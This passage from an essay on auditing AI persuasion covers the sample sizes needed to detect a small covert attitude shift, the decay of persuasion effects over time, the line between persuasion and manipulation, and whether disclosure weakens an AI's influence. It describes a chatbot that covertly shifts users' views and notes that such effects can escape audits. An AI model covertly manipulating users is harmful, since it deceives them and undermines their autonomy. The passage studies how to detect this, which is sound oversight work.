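A shift as small as the covert one is very hard to detect. To detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations in a simple comparison of two equal groups, an auditor would need about 13,600 people in each group, assuming the same error rates as in the earlier calculation. A shift of 0.36 would require only about 120 per group. Measuring people's views beforehand would reduce both numbers. Ana could not detect the smaller shift by examining her own record, whether it was text or a vector.

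In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with AI shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterward, but the shift was only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. An audit that measures attitudes only on the day of exposure could therefore greatly overstate the lasting change.

The small covert effect supports Tadepalli's argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the strong persuasion seen in studies has not appeared in the wider world. One reason, according to Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. But failing to observe persuasion is weak evidence that it isn't happening when few people outside the companies have the data to find it.

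Effect size also doesn't determine whether something counts as manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. By that definition, the covert chatbot was closer to manipulation even though it changed people's views less. Ashton and Franklin use a broader definition, under which people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening.

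Reading a chatbot's instructions can help an auditor detect covert persuasion if the operator has asked for it there, for example by telling the chatbot to argue against users' views. If training has produced the same behaviour without any such instruction, the auditor has to test the chatbot's conversations.

It is unclear how much it would help to tell users that an AI is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. In *Just the Facts* (2026), however, telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. The AI was much less effective when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments, so people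 may have still found its arguments convincing after the warning.

None of these experiments measured how a personalized feed changes people's tastes. The covert chatbot could act only when its topic came up, whereas a feed chooses the topic every time. The European Commission's preliminary finding about TikTok's "rabbit holes" concerns this kind of repetition in what the feed shows, but doesn't measure how much the feed changes what people want. To measure that, an operator could randomly assign some users to a less repetitive feed for several months, then offer both groups the same varied selection and compare what they choose.
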